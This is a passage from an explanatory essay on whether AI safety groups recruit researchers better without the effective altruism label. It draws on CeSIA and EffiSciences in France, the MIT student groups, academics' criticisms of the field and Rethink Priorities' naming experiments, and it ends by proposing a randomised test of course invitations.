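The French team's published figures don't show that recruitment kept pace with outreach. On a 2024 fundraising page, CeSIA said the team had reached more than 1,000 students and directed more than 30 towards careers in AI safety. EffiSciences had already reported 30 a year earlier, though the team may simply have rounded loosely.

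In July 2026, CeSIA wrote an open letter to the president of the European Commission urging Europe to enforce its AI law, according to the centre's *Attachez vos ceintures*. Six other European organisations joined it, as did Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Brando Benifei, one of the two members of the European Parliament who steered the law through. The letter shows that CeSIA has found influential allies, but not that more French researchers have entered the field.

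The network behind the French work changed much less than the name. Florent Berthet co-founded and ran EA France, then led EffiSciences and later helped found CeSIA. Jérémy Andréoletti, a co-founder of EffiSciences, also helped start the effective altruism group at ENS, and his Effective Altruism Forum profile lists his EffiSciences work under "Current EA projects". CeSIA's early funders included the European Union and Longview Philanthropy, which has close ties to effective altruism. The French example therefore shows what can happen when people from the movement present AI safety differently, but not what researchers outside it would have built.

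### AI safety groups and effective altruism groups

American organisers make stronger claims. *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023) is by an organiser who ran Stanford's effective altruism group, then helped set up an AI safety group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The AI safety programmes at MIT received about five times as many applications as the effective altruism ones after similar outreach, and the ratio was higher still among applicants with relevant backgrounds. About two dozen winners and top performers from international competitions took part in the AI safety programmes, but very few in the effective altruism ones. The organiser reports a similar pattern at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, and says graduate students and professors engaged much more with AI safety groups.

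In October 2025, MacAskill wrote in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that AI safety groups were "often displacing EA groups" on campuses. He wants effective altruism to grow, so he had no reason to exaggerate this.

But the MIT groups differed in what they offered as well as in name. A computer science student who wants to learn how language models work has an obvious reason to choose a course on AI over one on doing good. The organiser says the technical focus helped attract senior people. The organiser also admits that the samples were small and the AI safety groups were new. All four universities are in the United States or Britain.

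Students may also ignore a group because they can't tell from its name that it discusses AI safety. In a discussion of *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, a reader recalled meeting someone like this at a 2023 effective altruism conference in London. The name hadn't put this person off, but they hadn't known that anyone would discuss AI safety there, and came only because somebody suggested it after an AI safety fellowship. If this is common, an effective altruism group could attract more researchers by putting "AI safety" on its posters, without hiding who runs it.

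### What academics distrust

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published around the end of 2025, describes academics' suspicion of AI safety, which a new name would not remove. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared it to how you feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics considered the field "very fringe". Their remarks resemble the warnings about a doomsday cult that Araujo heard of in Brazil.

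Many of the reasons reported in Transformer are about how AI safety researchers work. They often publish on LessWrong instead of in journals or at conferences. They depend on a small circle of funders, and many of them live with, date and hire each other. Language-processing researchers complain that newcomers from AI safety ignore the existing literature and rediscover its methods. Krueger once asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, and one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

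An accredited course with an exam addresses some of this, because a university has to approve it and the teachers have to defend the material to students who know machine learning. EffiSciences could have taught the same course under the effective-altruist name if the universities had agreed, and a group could call itself an AI safety institute and go on publishing only on its friends' forum.

The suspicion seems to be fading anyway. Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, so the magazine was criticising its own funder's circle. But it quotes academics in North America, and academics in France or India may have different complaints.

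### Experiments on the names

Researchers at the think tank Rethink Priorities tested the names directly in three pilot studies of the general public. Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research* records a grant of $88,240 for this work.

In the first study, about 1,400 American adults rated causes, each randomly described in a more moderate or a more controversial way. For AI, the moderate description was about making advanced AI safe "through research and regulation", and the controversial one was about threats that could extinguish humanity. People generally liked the controversial versions less. The difference was large for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds, but almost zero for climate change and pandemics. The researchers do not list AI in either group.

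The second study tested names and ideas separately by randomly dividing about 2,100 American adults into three groups. One saw only names such as "effective altruism", "existential risk reduction" and "longtermism", another saw only descriptions of the ideas, and the third saw both. Longtermism did poorly in all three groups, so people disliked the idea as well as the word. Most of the other names, including "effective altruism", did better when shown with a description. On their own, those names drew many neutral answers, probably because people didn't know what they meant.

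The third study is the most useful here because it compared movements against specific causes. About 1,200 British adults read each name with its description and rated it from 1 to 7.

| Name and description | Average rating | Share expected to rate AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

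Effective altruism scored about the same as effective giving. Judging by the British public, an organiser would gain a little goodwill by talking about AI safety instead of effective altruism, and much more by talking about it instead of longtermism. EffiSciences dropped the effective-altruism name, which was less damaging than longtermism.

These results are also a reason not to rely on intuition. The researchers invited people to bet on six of the comparisons in online prediction markets, and the markets' forecasts were wrong for four of them. For example, the forecasts had effective altruism beating global catastrophic risk reduction, and effective giving beating AI safety.

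The studies have serious limits as evidence about recruiting researchers. The participants were ordinary adults rather than researchers, and all lived in the United States or Britain. They only had to say how much they liked each idea, which takes much less effort than applying for a course. Each participant also rated several items, which encourages comparisons that a student seeing a single poster would not make. The Rethink Priorities team says that estimating how many people each name would attract requires showing each person only one name. It planned to do this with realistic advertisements and count how many people joined a mailing list.

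Law and colleagues' broken-bottle exercise is the closest test of this question in middle-income countries, but it did not compare names. Among AI researchers, the closest test is Grace's experiment with survey invitations, but none of the logos she mentions belonged to an effective altruism organisation.

### Objections to a change of name

A new name can look like concealment. In April 2025 a blogger called Matt complained that prominent people with close ties to effective altruism were disclaiming it in a "misleading and non-transparent" way. The organiser at MIT suggests that salaries for student organisers and expensive venues are more socially acceptable when a group does not act in the name of altruism. A sceptical professor who reads that could reasonably wonder whether the new name serves other purposes too.

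This charge applies only partly to CeSIA. It has published the names of its main funders, and its fundraising page mentions Berthet's time at EA France. But both pages are in English and mainly reach people who already know the movement. In its French newsletter, *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* describes the centre as a non-profit for training, research and information about AI, and leaves out this history. A short note in French about its founders and funders would take little effort and would answer most of the objection.

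Alix Pham, who was working for EA Switzerland and later joined CeSIA's board, argued for openness about ties to effective altruism in *On owning our EA affiliation* (2024). Pham worries that if everyone who does good work hides the connection, the public will associate effective altruism only with its scandals. Pham describes an AI governance organisation that had always been open about its founders' ties to the movement. After OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, which many people blamed on effective altruists, the organisation's outside contacts asked its leaders to explain what had happened and continued to trust them. But people who disliked the connection may never have become contacts.

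Pham also admits that the name has drawbacks. Several people, especially in policy, had declined to speak at EA Switzerland's events or even to advertise them. One said they would happily take part if the event had a different brand. This is the most direct evidence from continental Europe that the name itself can put someone off, but it concerns only one person.

Some people might never join AI safety without effective altruism's philosophy. MacAskill argues that effective altruists contribute far more to the field than other recruits do, because they look for neglected problems, change their minds quickly and accept personal sacrifices. As evidence, he quotes a list of prominent AI safety researchers with ties to the movement. The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because effective altruists were among the few people working on AI safety ten years ago and so have had the most time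 to become prominent.

A more serious concern is that people recruited without the philosophy may be less committed to safety work. Readers of the MIT organiser's post knew of people who had come through AI safety programmes, failed to find safety jobs and taken jobs making AI more capable. Someone who joined out of moral conviction might keep looking for safety work longer, though effective altruists have also taken jobs making AI more capable. The philosophy does attract some people, such as Mubarak in Nigeria, while others want to work on AI risk but reject longtermism. An organiser can serve both groups by teaching the technical material first and offering the philosophy as an optional evening discussion.

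### A fair test

As in Brazil, before-and-after comparisons cannot show whether dropping the label brings in more researchers. FTX went bankrupt and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so AI safety groups would probably have grown relative to effective altruism groups even if names made no difference. EffiSciences' first hackathon drew about 150 students a month earlier, so some French students were interested before ChatGPT.

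A better test would offer one course and randomly vary the invitation. One version would advertise an AI safety course. Another would add that an effective altruism group was running it. A third would call it an effective altruism course about AI. If the second version drew fewer applicants than the first, the likely reason would be the movement's reputation. If the third drew fewer than the second, the reason would probably be that students were unsure what the course was about. All the invitations would go out in the same week, so public excitement about AI would affect them equally.

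The test would need to be large. Suppose 3 per cent of students apply after one invitation and 2 per cent after another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, organisers would have to send each version to about 3,800 students, more than five times as many as EffiSciences reached by June 2023. Several universities would have to take part, preferably in more than one country, since students in Jakarta might not recognise a name that students in Paris distrust. Before the course starts, the organisers should tell every applicant who is paying for it and record how many then withdraw. They should also check a year later who is still working on AI safety, because the name that attracts more students may not lead more of them to stay in the field.
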